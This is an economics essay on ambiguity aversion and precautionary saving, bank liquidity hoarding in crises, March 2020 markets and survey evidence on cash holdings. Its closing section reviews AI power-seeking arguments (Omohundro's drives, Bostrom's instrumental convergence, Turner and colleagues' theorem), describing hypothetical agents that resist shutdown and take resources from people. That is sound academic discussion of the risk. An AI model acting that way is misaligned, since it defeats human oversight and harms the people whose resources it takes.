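Both doubt and risk aversion increase precautionary saving. In *Robust Permanent Income in General Equilibrium*, an early version of their work, Luo, Nie and Young (2015) concluded that risk aversion matters more, but their formula guarantees this result. Precautionary saving in the formula is proportional to γ(1 + θ), where γ measures risk aversion and θ measures doubt. A 10% rise in γ therefore always increases saving by 10%, while a 10% rise in θ always increases it by less.

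The later paper, *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality*, separates the attitude to risk from ψ, the willingness to shift spending over time. Precautionary saving is then proportional to

γ + θ/ψ

and either term can be larger. With γ = 3 and ψ = 0.5, a 10% rise in risk aversion increases saving by 6% when θ is 1, compared with 4% for a 10% rise in doubt. When θ is 5, the figures are about 2% and 8%. Luo and colleagues accordingly withdrew the general claim and wrote that risk aversion "does not clearly dominate". They also point out that neither parameter has natural units, so it's unclear what a 10% rise in either one means.

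Incomes in this model are persistent, yet more doubt always raises precautionary saving at a given interest rate. The reversal in Ma and colleagues' example cannot occur here. With exponential utility and normally distributed shocks, doubt lowers the value of every future state by the same amount, so the gap between good and bad states does not change and only the direct effect remains.

Using incomes from a long-running survey of American households, Luo and colleagues calculate how far doubt lowers the interest rate. The equilibrium rate is 2.92% when households have no doubt, 2.63% when θ is 1, and 1.98% when θ is 5. Neither level of doubt is unreasonable, because a statistician with 31 years of data would confuse the worst case with the reference model 40% of the time when θ is 1 and 16% of the time when θ is 5. The actual US real rate averaged about 1.9% between 1981 and 2010. To match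 it, the model needs a risk aversion of 14.5 if households have no doubt, but only 4.5 if θ is 5.

They estimate that a household would pay 15.1% of its initial wealth to be rid of model doubt. This figure comes from a version of the model that includes shares, in which θ is 2.9. Wealth here includes the present value of future earnings, so the sum is far larger than 15% of a typical bank balance. If θ were 50% larger, the figure would be 19%.

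The 15% estimate compares an economy where everyone doubts with one where nobody does, and the two have different interest rates. In the version without shares, the whole loss comes from the lower interest rate in the economy with doubt. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a single household would pay to resolve its own doubts while everyone else kept theirs.

Doubt also makes protection against ordinary income risk more valuable. In the same model, a policy that cuts the variance of household income by 10% is worth 16.9% of initial income to a household with doubts and 7.4% to one without. Much of the demand for reserves in these models comes from risks that households cannot insure, so better insurance would reduce that demand even if their doubts stayed the same.

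## Banks and traders in a crisis: hoarding liquidity when models fail

Many households save because nobody will insure their incomes, but banks and traders can insure one another by lending to whichever needs cash first. *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) shows how doubt can make them withdraw this insurance in a crisis. Each then keeps its cash for itself, so a bank in trouble gets less help, even though no bank is saving more or seeking control over another.

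A flight to quality is a sudden, widespread move out of risky assets and into safe ones. In *Flights to Safety*, Baele, Bekaert and colleagues (2019) searched daily returns from 23 countries between 1980 and 2015 for days of market stress when share prices fell sharply and government bonds rose. Such days made up less than 2% of the sample, and about 94% of the episodes lasted three days or less. Government bonds beat shares by about 2.7 percentage points on those days. In the United States, investors also moved large sums from share funds into government bond and money market funds.

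### Two waves of shocks

Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model begins when a crisis is already under way. Many identical banks (they could also be hedge funds or trading desks) each hold an amount Z of liquid assets. A bank may suddenly need cash, for example to cover withdrawals. With probability φ(1), a first wave of these shocks hits a random half of the banks. A second wave may follow and hit the other half. The probability of both waves, φ(2), is lower than φ(1) because the second wave can't come without the first.

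The banks agree in advance how to share their cash. A bank hit in the first wave can spend c₁, and a bank hit in the second can spend c₂. Each wave hits half of the banks, so c₁ + c₂ = 2Z. If the second wave never comes, the banks the first wave missed keep the remaining cash. Cash has diminishing marginal utility u′ for a bank that needs it urgently, and a constant value of β per unit for a bank that still has it when the crisis ends.

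Banks without doubts choose the split at which

φ(1)u′(c₁) = φ(2)u′(c₂) + β(φ(1) − φ(2))

The left side is the value of promising one more unit to the first wave, and the right side is the value of keeping it for a second wave or, if there is none, until the end of the crisis. Since the first wave is more likely, banks in it get more than Z and banks in the second get less.

As an example, suppose Z = 100, utility is logarithmic, φ(1) = 20%, φ(2) = 10% and β = 0.005. (These numbers are not from the paper.) Banks in the first wave get 117 and banks in the second get 83. In effect, each bank still waiting lends 17 to one already in trouble.

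### Doubt about one's place in the queue

The banks know how likely each wave is, and each knows its own overall chance of needing cash, which is 15% in the example. But a bank doesn't know whether its own need will come before or after everyone else's, and it can't learn this from past data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, banks knew what they owed to others but not whether they would receive the money owed to them.

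An average bank has a 10% chance of being in the first wave and a 5% chance of being in the second. A bank that doubts these figures apply to it thinks its own chances could differ by up to K in either direction, with the total still at 15%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule, it plans for the worst case. Being in the second wave is worse, because c₂ is less than c₁, so the bank plans as if its chances were 10% − K for the first wave and 5% + K for the second. It then wants more cash set aside for the second wave, which leaves less to lend in the first.

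| Doubt K, in percentage points | Feared chance of being first | Feared chance of being second | Cash in the first wave | Cash in the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 117 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 5.5% | 110 | 90 |
| 1 | 9% | 6% | 103 | 97 |
| 1.25 | 8.75% | 6.25% | 100 | 100 |

Doubt of only K = 1.25 points ends the insurance altogether, and every bank keeps its own 100 and lends nothing. More doubt has no further effect, because a bank that gets the same amount in either wave no longer cares which one it is in. Even strong doubt doesn't lead any bank in this model to seek more than its own 100.

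Caballero and Krishnamurthy call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. It is ambiguity rather than misspecification, because the banks can list all the probabilities they are considering.

### Why the fears cannot all come true

Any one bank could be right to fear that it will be hit late. But the second wave hits only half of the banks, so if every bank really had a 6.25% chance of being in it, the chance of a second wave would have to be 12.5%. The banks all know that this chance is 10% and that they cannot all be hit later than average, but each is deciding only about its own cash.

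Hoarding does the most harm when the crisis ends after one wave. Banks in trouble have 100 to spend instead of 117, while the others finish with 100 unused instead of 83. At the margin, a unit of cash is worth twice as much to a bank in trouble as to one that escaped. Averaged over crises with one wave and with two, hoarding banks would need about 1.2% more cash to be as well off as banks that insure each other. If the chance of a second wave were 5% instead of 10%, they would need about 3.8% more, because the cash held back for it would more often go unused.

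A central bank that cares about the average outcome would move cash back towards the first wave, even without better information than the banks have. When it adds up the banks' chances of being hit in each wave, the doubts about who comes first cancel out, and only the known probabilities of the two waves remain. Caballero and Krishnamurthy show that any of the uncertain banks would reach the same conclusion if it had to decide for all of them.

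Banks might prefer to keep the plans they chose, because hoarding is the best plan under each bank's own worst-case probabilities. By that standard, the central bank has nothing to correct. Caballero and Krishnamurthy instead judge plans by the cash banks actually have when they need it. If the crisis happened many times, with banks hit in a new order each time, a bank would on average do better under the central bank's plan. Banks that correctly believe they will be hit late would lose from the change, but if the change is small, their loss is tiny compared with the gain to the others.

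I find the assumption about what banks know harder to accept.

A bank that no longer trusts its models would probably also doubt the 10% chance of a second wave. If all banks feared the chance was higher, their fears could all be true at once, and it would be much harder to show that the hoarding was wasteful.

### Scarce cash and the value of a pledge

Doubt does not lead to hoarding if cash is plentiful. Let c* be the level of spending at which another unit is worth the same to a bank in trouble as to a bank after the crisis, so that u′(c*) = β. In the example, c* is 200. If each bank had at least that much cash, it could meet its own needs in either wave, and its place in the queue would not matter to it. Banks hoard out of doubt only if Z is below c*. Losses early in a crisis make hoarding more likely because they reduce banks' remaining cash.

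When cash is scarce, a lender of last resort, usually the central bank, can do more good than the size of its pledge suggests. Suppose that the banks in the example are hoarding, and the central bank promises 10 to every bank in the second wave. The banks now need to hold back less of their own cash for that wave, so they change their plans to give a bank in either wave 105. Banks in the first wave gain 5, although the central bank has promised them nothing, and in half of all crises it pays nothing at all.

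For a small pledge, the total benefit in this example is 25% larger than the direct benefit to banks in the second wave. If banks did not doubt their models, there would be no extra benefit, because they would already be dividing their cash in the best way. The extra benefit also disappears if banks do not believe the pledge. They could have reason not to, because a central bank that made the pledge only for its effect on the first wave might not want to pay when the second one came.

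If the central bank instead promises help to the first wave, banks move more of their own cash to the second wave, where they already hold too much, and the total benefit is 12.5% smaller than the direct benefit. The central bank also has to pay in every crisis. Caballero and Krishnamurthy extend the model to many waves and conclude that a central bank should pledge its resources to the last wave first, then work backwards.

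Banks here protect themselves less when they expect a central bank rescue, which is the moral hazard that critics of such support often warn about. But the protection they give up is against a danger for which they had over-prepared.

### Crises that took people by surprise

Caballero and Krishnamurthy have four American episodes in mind, including the Penn Central default of 1970 and the stock market crash of October 1987. Penn Central, a railroad, defaulted on short-term debt that had a top credit rating. Investors had to rethink how they judged credit risk, and many other companies temporarily could not borrow in the short-term debt market. In 1987, share prices fell so fast that traders questioned their models and pulled back from the market.

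In 1998, Russia defaulted, and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, then nearly collapsed. Russian, Brazilian and US bond spreads moved together in a way that standard risk models had not allowed for. The model represents these events with an investment bank whose trading desks share a pool of capital. After the default, a desk in an unrelated market worries that other desks will use up the pool first, and asks for more capital of its own. Every market then has less capital to absorb a shock. This fits evidence that the market for American mortgage-backed securities, which had little to do with Russia, also became less liquid that autumn.

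The last episode is the aftermath of 11 September 2001, when regulators feared that banks would hoard cash and halt the payments system.

Other shocks of similar size caused no such flight, including the sharp drop in share prices in 1989, Mercury Finance's default on its short-term debt in 1997, and the hedge fund Amaranth's huge losses in 2006. Caballero and Krishnamurthy argue that the difference was novelty, since by 2006 lenders had learned from 1998 how a hedge fund can fail. This suggests a way to tell doubt from risk aversion, since risk-averse investors pull back whenever risk is high, while doubtful ones pull back when the risk is unfamiliar.

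The examples are suggestive, but they do not test the model. It is easy to call a shock new once people have panicked, and the model does not explain what sets off the doubt. A fair test would have to rate the novelty of each shock before looking at how markets responded.

### March 2020: when safe assets were hard to sell

In late February 2020, early in the COVID-19 crisis, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as in an ordinary flight to quality. By mid-March they were selling government bonds too. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, calls this second phase a "dash for cash" in its *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020).

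Between 9 and 18 March 2020, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds rose by 0.64 percentage points, as Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) reports in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020*. This means the price of such a bond fell roughly 6% while share prices were also falling. The depth of the ten-year Treasury market, a measure of how much investors can trade without moving the price, fell 93% from its February average.

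The working-paper version of Vissing-Jorgensen's study, *The Treasury market in spring 2020* (2021), traces the turmoil to mutual funds, foreign official agencies and hedge funds that urgently needed cash, and rules out fear of US default or inflation as the main cause. A Treasury bond was still a safe asset for an investor who could hold it for ten years, but it was not liquid for one who had to sell it that week.

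Many companies and households use money market funds almost like bank accounts. In March, investors withdrew $125 billion from American funds that hold short-term private debt, about 11% of those funds' assets, and put more than $800 billion into funds that hold government debt. They wanted government debt that was close to cash, even as other investors sold longer-term bonds from the same government.

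Companies also drew on their bank credit lines at a record pace, partly as a precaution. Caballero and Krishnamurthy had described this kind of run, in which companies borrow early because they fear the bank's terms will get worse. But their model has only one liquid asset, which is always safe and easy to spend, so it cannot explain why investors would sell Treasury bonds to get cash.

Doubt alone also doesn't easily explain how the market responded to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On 15 March the Fed announced large purchases of Treasury bonds, yet yields kept rising. They fell after it stepped up its buying on 19 March, and its purchases exceeded $1 trillion in the first quarter. Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) argues in *Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* that a central bank can stop a run without buying anything, but must buy much more to meet a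 need for cash. If doubt had been the only problem, a credible promise to buy should have done more to lower yields.

Promises of support seem to have worked better elsewhere. The Federal Reserve announced a facility to support money market funds on 18 March, and by the end of April the funds that had suffered withdrawals were back to their earlier size. The Financial Stability Board also judged that announcements were particularly important in restoring confidence. But this doesn't show that ambiguity drove the withdrawals, because a promise can also stop an ordinary run.

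### Hoarding without ambiguity

In Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's classic model of a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, even if they have no doubts about probabilities. In March 2020, some investors in money market funds had a similar reason to withdraw before others did, since a fund could charge fees or block withdrawals if its liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets.

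Baele and colleagues describe two further explanations. In a model by Dimitri Vayanos, fund managers fear that their clients will withdraw money when markets are volatile, so they sell whatever would be hard to sell later. In one by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, lenders demand more margin, or security, from traders when volatility rises, which forces the traders to sell. A trader might also hoard cash to profit by buying from desperate sellers at low prices.

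By March 2020, many hedge funds had used borrowed money to buy Treasury bonds while selling futures contracts on them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes this trade as earning the small difference between the two prices. *LTCM Redux?* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential reports that large funds file with US regulators. The average fund that traded Treasury bonds cut both its holdings and its bets against Treasuries by about 25% in March, and ended the month with 20% more cash.

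Neither lenders nor clients forced most of this selling. The funds' main source of loans held steady, and clients withdrew less than 2% of the funds' assets over the quarter. Expected withdrawals probably mattered more, since funds whose clients had to wait longer to withdraw, or had been steadier in the past, kept more of their positions. However, funds using the bonds-and-futures strategy had to post much more margin than other funds.

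Internal risk limits played a part too. On average, the funds estimated a 5% chance of losing more than 4.7% in a month, and in March they lost about 10%. Those closest to their limits beforehand cut back the most. A fund can obey such a limit without doubting its model, but a loss about twice the 4.7% threshold is also a good reason to start doubting it. One way to separate the two motives would be to check whether a fund keeps selling once it is back within its limit. A fund that sold only because of the limit should stop, while one that no longer trusts the calculation behind the limit might continue.

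Kruttli and colleagues found little sign of hoarding for profit. The funds did not take advantage of the price gaps they normally exploit, even though these had widened, and those that sold the most earned worse returns afterwards. Some funds may still have been waiting for bargains and earned poor returns because the Federal Reserve's purchases ended the opportunity sooner than they expected. But traders who hoarded to buy cheaply should have bought at least something while prices were low.

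So the evidence from March 2020 can be explained without ambiguity, though ambiguity may have contributed. A better test would compare firms with similar losses, clients and loans but different experience of the kind of shock that hit them. If ambiguity matters, the less experienced firms should hoard more liquidity.

### Protection at other people's expense

A crisis that lasts a few days leaves little time for saving, and in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model the total amount of cash is fixed. The hedge funds raised cash mainly by selling other assets. Maenhout's investor does the same when he moves money out of shares because of doubt, but selling is more harmful when everyone wants to sell and few can buy. The Financial Stability Board considered the defensive behaviour of individual firms rational and consistent with good risk management, but together the firms wanted far more cash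 than the system could supply.

Whether hoarding counts as acquisition is less clear. A company that draws its credit line early gets cash that the bank might have lent to someone else, as a household does when it empties a shared credit line before the others can use it. A bank that refuses to lend takes nothing from anyone, but a bank in the first wave still has 17 less than it would have had, whether the others were protecting themselves or trying to gain power over it.

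The motive for hoarding affects what happens to the cash. A bank that hoards for protection can start lending again once the danger has passed, because it no longer needs the extra cash. A trader who hoards to buy assets cheaply spends the cash during the crisis, when others are most desperate to sell, and ends up owning their assets.

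## Surveys and company accounts: do ambiguity-averse people and firms hold more cash?

Nobody measured how much the hedge funds of March 2020 disliked ambiguity, so other motives could explain why they sold. Household surveys allow a more direct test, because researchers can offer people an Ellsberg-style choice and compare their answers with what they own. In the United States, ambiguity-averse people own fewer shares than others. In France, ambiguity-averse investors keep about as much in safe funds as everyone else, and their portfolios are more volatile. Companies with more ambiguity-averse investors tend to hold less cash.

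### Putting a number on ambiguity aversion

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,258 members of the American Life Panel, a representative group of US households, in spring 2012 for *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*. Each respondent chose between two boxes of 100 balls and could win $15 by drawing a purple one. Box K held 50 purple and 50 orange balls, while Box U held an unknown mix. Respondents who chose Box K then chose again with only 25 purple balls in it, and those who chose Box U chose again with 75 purple balls in Box K.

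After up to four rounds, the researchers had each respondent's matching probability, the known chance of winning at which the two boxes were equally attractive. They subtracted this from 50% to measure ambiguity aversion, so a respondent with a matching probability of 40% scored 10 points.

About 52% of respondents were ambiguity-averse, 10% were neutral and 38% preferred the unknown box. The average score was 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 21. The results below compare people one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between someone who is indifferent when Box K has 50 purple balls and someone who is indifferent when it has 29.

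### What ambiguity-averse Americans own

| Outcome | Who | Average | Change with one standard deviation more ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns any shares | 2,943 respondents | 23% | −2.0 points |
| Owns any shares | 1,881 with at least $500 in financial assets | 37% | −3.7 points |
| Fraction of financial assets in shares | 731 shareholders | 51% | −4.0 points |
| Owns foreign shares | 779 respondents | 13% | −2.6 points |
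| Owns foreign shares | 258 shareholders | 27% | −8.0 points |
| Owns shares in their employer | 664 employees | 5% | +1.4 points |

These figures leave out 401(k) retirement accounts, where an employer's default option may have determined the shares held. They allow for wealth, income, age, education and many other characteristics. The weakest results, for the fraction held in shares and for employer shares, are statistically significant only at the 10% level.

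Financial assets here also include bank accounts, certificates of deposit and bonds, so a household with a smaller fraction in shares has a larger fraction in those. The first and third rows imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion moves about 2% of the average household's financial assets out of shares, assuming that people who stay out of the market would otherwise have held a typical amount of shares. The figures don't separate deposits from bonds, so they are evidence of a demand for safety but not for liquidity.

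The effect on shareholders is small compared with the theory's worked examples. Under Maenhout's rule, a drop in the allocation to shares from 51.4% to 47.4% requires γ + θ to rise by about 8%. If the sum starts at 5, θ rises by 0.4, whereas the examples often raised it by 5. However, a dislike of boxes with unknown contents may be a poor guide to how much someone doubts the stock market, and errors in the survey answers would make the measured effect too small.

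The results for foreign and employer shares fit the prediction that investors move towards the assets they doubt least. Among the 155 employees in the sample who owned any shares, one standard deviation more ambiguity aversion raised the chance of owning their employer's shares by 11.7 percentage points.

Dimmock and colleagues also expected ambiguity aversion to matter most among people who feel they know little about shares. It lowered share ownership by 4.6 points among respondents who rated their knowledge of the stock market as very low, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among the rest. The difference between the groups was not significant either. An earlier Dutch survey by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker had found a significant link between ambiguity aversion and share ownership only among people who felt they knew little about future returns.

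Almost four in ten respondents preferred the unknown box, so some people are willing to buy the assets that ambiguity-averse people want to sell. Dimmock and colleagues put their survey estimates into a model of asset prices and found that these opposing demands weaken the effect of ambiguity aversion on the equity premium.

### French investors who took more risk

*Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices* (Bianchi and Tallon, 2017) takes its data on holdings from a financial company's records instead of asking people what they owned. The data cover 511 French clients, month by month, from September 2002 to April 2011. All of them held *assurance vie*, a popular savings contract in which the client divides money between bond funds with guaranteed capital and riskier funds that mostly hold shares. The riskier funds made up 23% of the average contract.

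Clients chose between a 50% chance of winning €1,000 and a completely unknown chance of winning it. A second question changed the known chance to 40% or 60%, depending on the first answer. The two answers placed each client on a scale from 1 (least ambiguity-averse) to 4 (most), and 70% of clients scored 4.

Bianchi and Tallon found no sign that ambiguity-averse clients hold more in the guaranteed funds. Each step up the ambiguity-aversion scale raised the fraction in riskier funds by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The margin of error allows a fall of up to about 1.5 points a step, which is hard to reconcile with the 4-point fall among American shareholders, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

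The ambiguity-averse clients' portfolios were also more volatile, by about 9% of the average volatility for each step, because they were less diversified. Their returns depended more on the French stock market relative to the world market, and broad market movements explained less of the changes in their returns. A portfolio with more ordinary risk can still feel cautious to a client who regards French shares as familiar and foreign ones as ambiguous.

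These clients earned about 0.15 percentage points a year more for each step up the scale. Their returns were higher when markets rose and lower when markets fell. Their preference for French shares probably doesn't explain the higher returns, because the French index earned less than the world index over the period. Bianchi and Tallon take the result as evidence against the idea that ambiguity-averse investors must earn less and gradually disappear from the market. However, one nine-year sample cannot establish that such investors earn more in general.

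The French and American results conflict less than they appear to. Much of the American effect comes from people who own no shares, and the French study, which looked at clients who already had an investment contract, was poorly suited to finding such people. The contracts also made up only about 10% of clients' total wealth on average, so an ambiguity-averse client could have kept more in the bank without it showing in the company's records. However, the findings did not vary with the fraction of wealth held with the company, which makes a large hidden difference in bank holdings less likely. The two studies agree on the choice between domestic and foreign shares.

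### Selling in a crash, or buying

The studies differ more clearly on what ambiguity-averse people do when prices fall. In a survey from May 2009, about 7% of the Americans who had owned shares before the financial crisis had actively sold some during it. A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion raised the chance of selling by 4.5 percentage points. The sample had 524 people, so this result depends on only a few dozen sellers. Dimmock and colleagues also measured ambiguity aversion three years after the sales, though they doubt that selling shares in 2008 would change how someone chose between boxes in 2012.

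The clients in Bianchi and Tallon's study tended to do the opposite. When market movements changed the fraction of a contract held in riskier funds, the least ambiguity-averse clients reversed about 53% of the change and the most ambiguity-averse about 67%. They moved money into riskier funds after those funds had done badly and out of them after they had done well. The pattern remained after Bianchi and Tallon excluded clients who had asked the company to rebalance for them.

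The French clients behave like Maenhout's investor, and the Americans more like the investor in Balter and colleagues' model who fears runs of bad years. Both findings could be correct, because the French estimate averages over nine years of mostly ordinary months and the American one covers only the crisis. An investor might rebalance calmly for years, then stop trusting their model of returns when something unfamiliar happens. A single question about coloured balls can't detect this change, because it measures dislike of unknown odds but not beliefs about share prices.

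### Asking about real investments

A Dutch study, *Ambiguity attitudes for real-world sources* (2024), used actual investments instead of the boxes. About 300 investors answered questions about the Dutch stock index, a world share index, Bitcoin and a company they knew well. For the Dutch index, the researchers divided the next month's possible changes into a fall of at least 4%, a rise of at least 4%, and anything in between. They found a matching probability for each event and its opposite.

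Suppose an investor finds a bet that the index will rise by at least 4% as attractive as a bet with a known 20% chance of winning, and finds the opposite bet as attractive as one with a known 65% chance. One of the two outcomes must happen, but the matching probabilities add up to only 85%, and the missing 15 points measure ambiguity aversion. A pessimist with no dislike of ambiguity might answer 10% and 90%, which still add up to 100%, so the method separates ambiguity aversion from pessimism.

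The same answers give a second measure. Let s be the average matching probability of the three single events and c the average for their opposites. For someone untroubled by ambiguity, s is one third and c is two thirds. A person with no idea how likely anything is might treat every bet as 50-50, which makes s and c equal. The index

a = 3 × (1/3 − (c − s))

is 0 for the first person and 1 for the second. In some models it measures how much ambiguity a person perceives, as distinct from how much they dislike it.

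About 60% of the investors were ambiguity-averse towards the four investments on average. Those who were ambiguity-averse towards one investment were usually ambiguity-averse towards the others, but perceived ambiguity varied by asset and was lower for the familiar company. Investors were more likely to own an asset if they perceived less ambiguity about it. More ambiguity-averse investors were less likely to own Bitcoin.

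However, only 2.4% of them (about seven people) held any cryptocurrency, and only 1.4% (about four) held a fund that tracked the world index. The result for the familiar company is based on more data, since 30% owned its shares. But people learn about companies they invest in and may name one as familiar for that reason, so ownership could be the cause of the low perceived ambiguity.

A person's dislike of ambiguity is fairly stable, but the amount of ambiguity they perceive depends on the asset. A strongly ambiguity-averse person could therefore have no reason to hold cash if another investment seems clear to them.

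### Risk aversion, knowledge, trust and careless answers

The two-box method largely removes risk aversion from the measure. Both boxes pay $15 or nothing, so a dislike of risk lowers the value of each in the same way. Dimmock and colleagues also controlled for risk aversion with separate questions, but more risk-averse people appeared slightly more likely to own shares, because of a few respondents who gave extremely risk-seeking answers. A control this noisy can't remove all the influence of risk aversion. The pattern of holdings is better evidence that risk aversion doesn't explain the results. A risk-averse employee should avoid the employer's shares and buy foreign ones to spread risk, but ambiguity-averse respondents did the opposite. Among the French clients, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion were not significantly related.

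In the American data, controlling for financial literacy did not weaken the link between ambiguity aversion and share ownership. Poor financial knowledge could have contributed to that link by keeping people out of the stock market and also making them wary of an unknown box. But ambiguity aversion was slightly higher among graduates and among people who scored higher on three financial literacy questions. Bianchi and Tallon found no significant relation between ambiguity aversion and the ability to calculate compound interest.

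Distrust is harder to rule out, because the American respondents couldn't choose the winning colour. A suspicious person might have avoided Box U because they thought someone had filled it with orange balls. Dimmock and colleagues later let 250 people choose the colour and compared them with 250 who had no choice. The average matching probabilities were 47.9% and 45.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the average ambiguity aversion in the main survey was about 2 points, so suspicion could account for much of that average without explaining why some people score far higher than others. The results for share ownership still held when the researchers controlled for general trust in other people.

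Careless or confused answers are a larger problem. At the end of the American survey, one check question set Box K's chance of winning 10 percentage points above the respondent's matching probability, and another set it 10 points below. When Box K was better, 30% of respondents still chose Box U, and when it was worse, 14% chose Box K. About four in ten people in the analysis of share ownership failed at least one check.

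Random errors like these normally make a real effect look smaller. The effect on share ownership was indeed larger among the consistent respondents, at 2.5 points instead of 2.0. But with a simpler measure, which records only whether someone chose Box K in the first round, the effect fell from 3.9 points to 3.1 among the consistent respondents and was no longer statistically significant. So the checks support the main result less firmly than Dimmock and colleagues suggest.

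Questions about real investments seem to produce steadier answers than questions about urns. In the Dutch study, repeated measures of the same person's ambiguity aversion had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Personal characteristics explained 23% of the differences between people, compared with at most 3% in earlier surveys that used urns.

### Do ambiguity-averse people save more?

All this evidence concerns how people divide their money. There is much less evidence on how much they save, and these studies come closest when they compare ambiguity aversion with wealth. Bianchi and Tallon found that wealthier clients were somewhat more ambiguity-averse, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. They report that Butler, Guiso and Jappelli (2014) found a strong positive relation between the two among Italian investors.

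Ambiguity-averse people would tend to be wealthier if doubt had made them save more for years, but wealth also comes from inheritance, high pay and good returns. The ambiguity-averse French clients had higher incomes and earned more on their contracts, so they could have become richer without saving a larger fraction of their income. Having money may also change how people answer the questions.

Even a direct comparison of saving could be misleading. In Maenhout's model, doubt can raise or lower saving, depending on ψ, the willingness to shift spending over time. A sample that mixed people with high and low ψ might show no average effect even if doubt had changed how much almost everyone saved.

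A good test would follow the same households for several years and record their income, spending and attitudes to ambiguity. The Dutch survey is a promising place to start because it already collects data every year on income, debts and assets, including savings accounts.

### Shareholders and managers

Companies hold cash partly to pay for future projects when outside finance is hard to get. Breuer, Rieger and Soypak (2017), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion*, model how investors who dislike uncertain returns value this cash. Their model predicts that the more ambiguity-averse investors are, the less a company's cash is worth to them, and their data support this prediction. Managers respond by holding less cash.

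Shareholders own a claim on whatever the company eventually does with its cash, rather than the cash itself. That claim can be ambiguous even though cash is the least ambiguous asset.

Suppose a company has 100 in cash, which it can pay out to shareholders or keep for a project that will return either 130 or 90. At even odds the project is worth 110, so shareholders who trust those odds want the company to keep the money. Ambiguity-averse shareholders who think the chance of success could be as low as 20% value the project at 98 and would rather have the 100 now.

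A manager's doubts can have the opposite effect. Suppose the manager could spend the 100 on a machine that is sure to return 110, but this would leave the company without cash, and it would lose 60 if a large customer then failed to pay. If the chance of this is 5%, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain of 10, so the machine is worth buying. A manager who fears that the chance could be 20% allows for an expected loss of 12 and keeps the cash.

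The shareholders doubt what the cash will earn, while the manager is unsure whether the company can do without it. Managers also doubt the returns on projects, and shareholders also worry about unpaid bills, so whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers cash holdings depends on which doubt is stronger and who decides. Breuer and colleagues' result therefore doesn't apply to every company with ambiguity-averse shareholders.

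In *The impact of ambiguity on managerial investment and cash holdings*, Neamtiu, Shroff and colleagues study how companies invest in periods of high macroeconomic ambiguity, when managers find it harder to form expectations about a project's returns. They look at changes in ambiguity over time, whereas household surveys compare people who dislike ambiguity to different degrees.

Researchers have to infer the amount of ambiguity from data. Bianchi and Tallon mention two approaches. Antoniou, Harris and Zhang use the spread of experts' forecasts, and Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng use the unpredictable part of economic statistics. Either measure can rise in a recession, when companies also have fewer good projects and banks lend less. Even managers who don't dislike ambiguity would then have reason to invest less and keep more cash, so a link between either measure and corporate cash would be weak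 evidence that ambiguity was the cause. A stronger test would compare companies with similar prospects and access to credit whose managers differ in measured ambiguity aversion.

A company's cash balance is also a poor guide to the reserves of the people who own it. If ambiguity-averse shareholders persuaded a company to pay out 100 in cash, its accounts would show 100 less and a household survey would show 100 more in their bank accounts, although nobody had saved anything.

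## The power-seeking argument applied to an agent that doubts its model

Households and companies hold cash because it can pay for almost anything. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that, for the same reason, an artificial agent would gather money, energy and computing power whatever its goal, and might take them from people. Doubt about its own model can increase such an agent's demand for reserves, but doesn't determine whether it would take them from people. We can't use models of robust investors to find out, because nobody in those models can take anything from anyone else.

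### Why almost any goal seems to favour resources

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Nothing in its goal makes it care who gets hurt. Omohundro made the same argument for almost every goal.

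The paper behind the talk, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), pairs acquiring resources with using them efficiently. An agent that becomes more efficient gets more done without leaving anyone else with less. But *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if others have resources, an agent will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim instrumental convergence. Some means raise the chances of achieving many different goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argues that even a superintelligent agent without rivals would want more than modest resources. It could use extra computing power to think faster or for longer, and extra matter to build backup systems and defences. As technology improved, extra resources would also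 take less effort to acquire, until even a small benefit justified acquiring them.

The backups and defences Bostrom describes are reserves in the ordinary sense, since they protect the agent against events it can't rule out. But he doesn't model the agent's doubts, so we can't tell from his argument how much those doubts matter.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows the plan that earns the most reward over time. The paper defines the power of a state as the reward the agent could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for the state itself.

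Suppose the agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in either room A or room B. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average. Staying on is worth 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can choose the better room. With ten rooms, staying on would be worth 10/11.

The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a room gets it in the other four. The theorem generalises this count. If one set of options contains a copy of another, possibly with the states relabelled, then at least as many rearrangements of any list of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues derive a tendency for very patient agents to avoid shutdown in many environments.

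The theorem covers keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so a count that gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight may be a poor guide to the agents people build.

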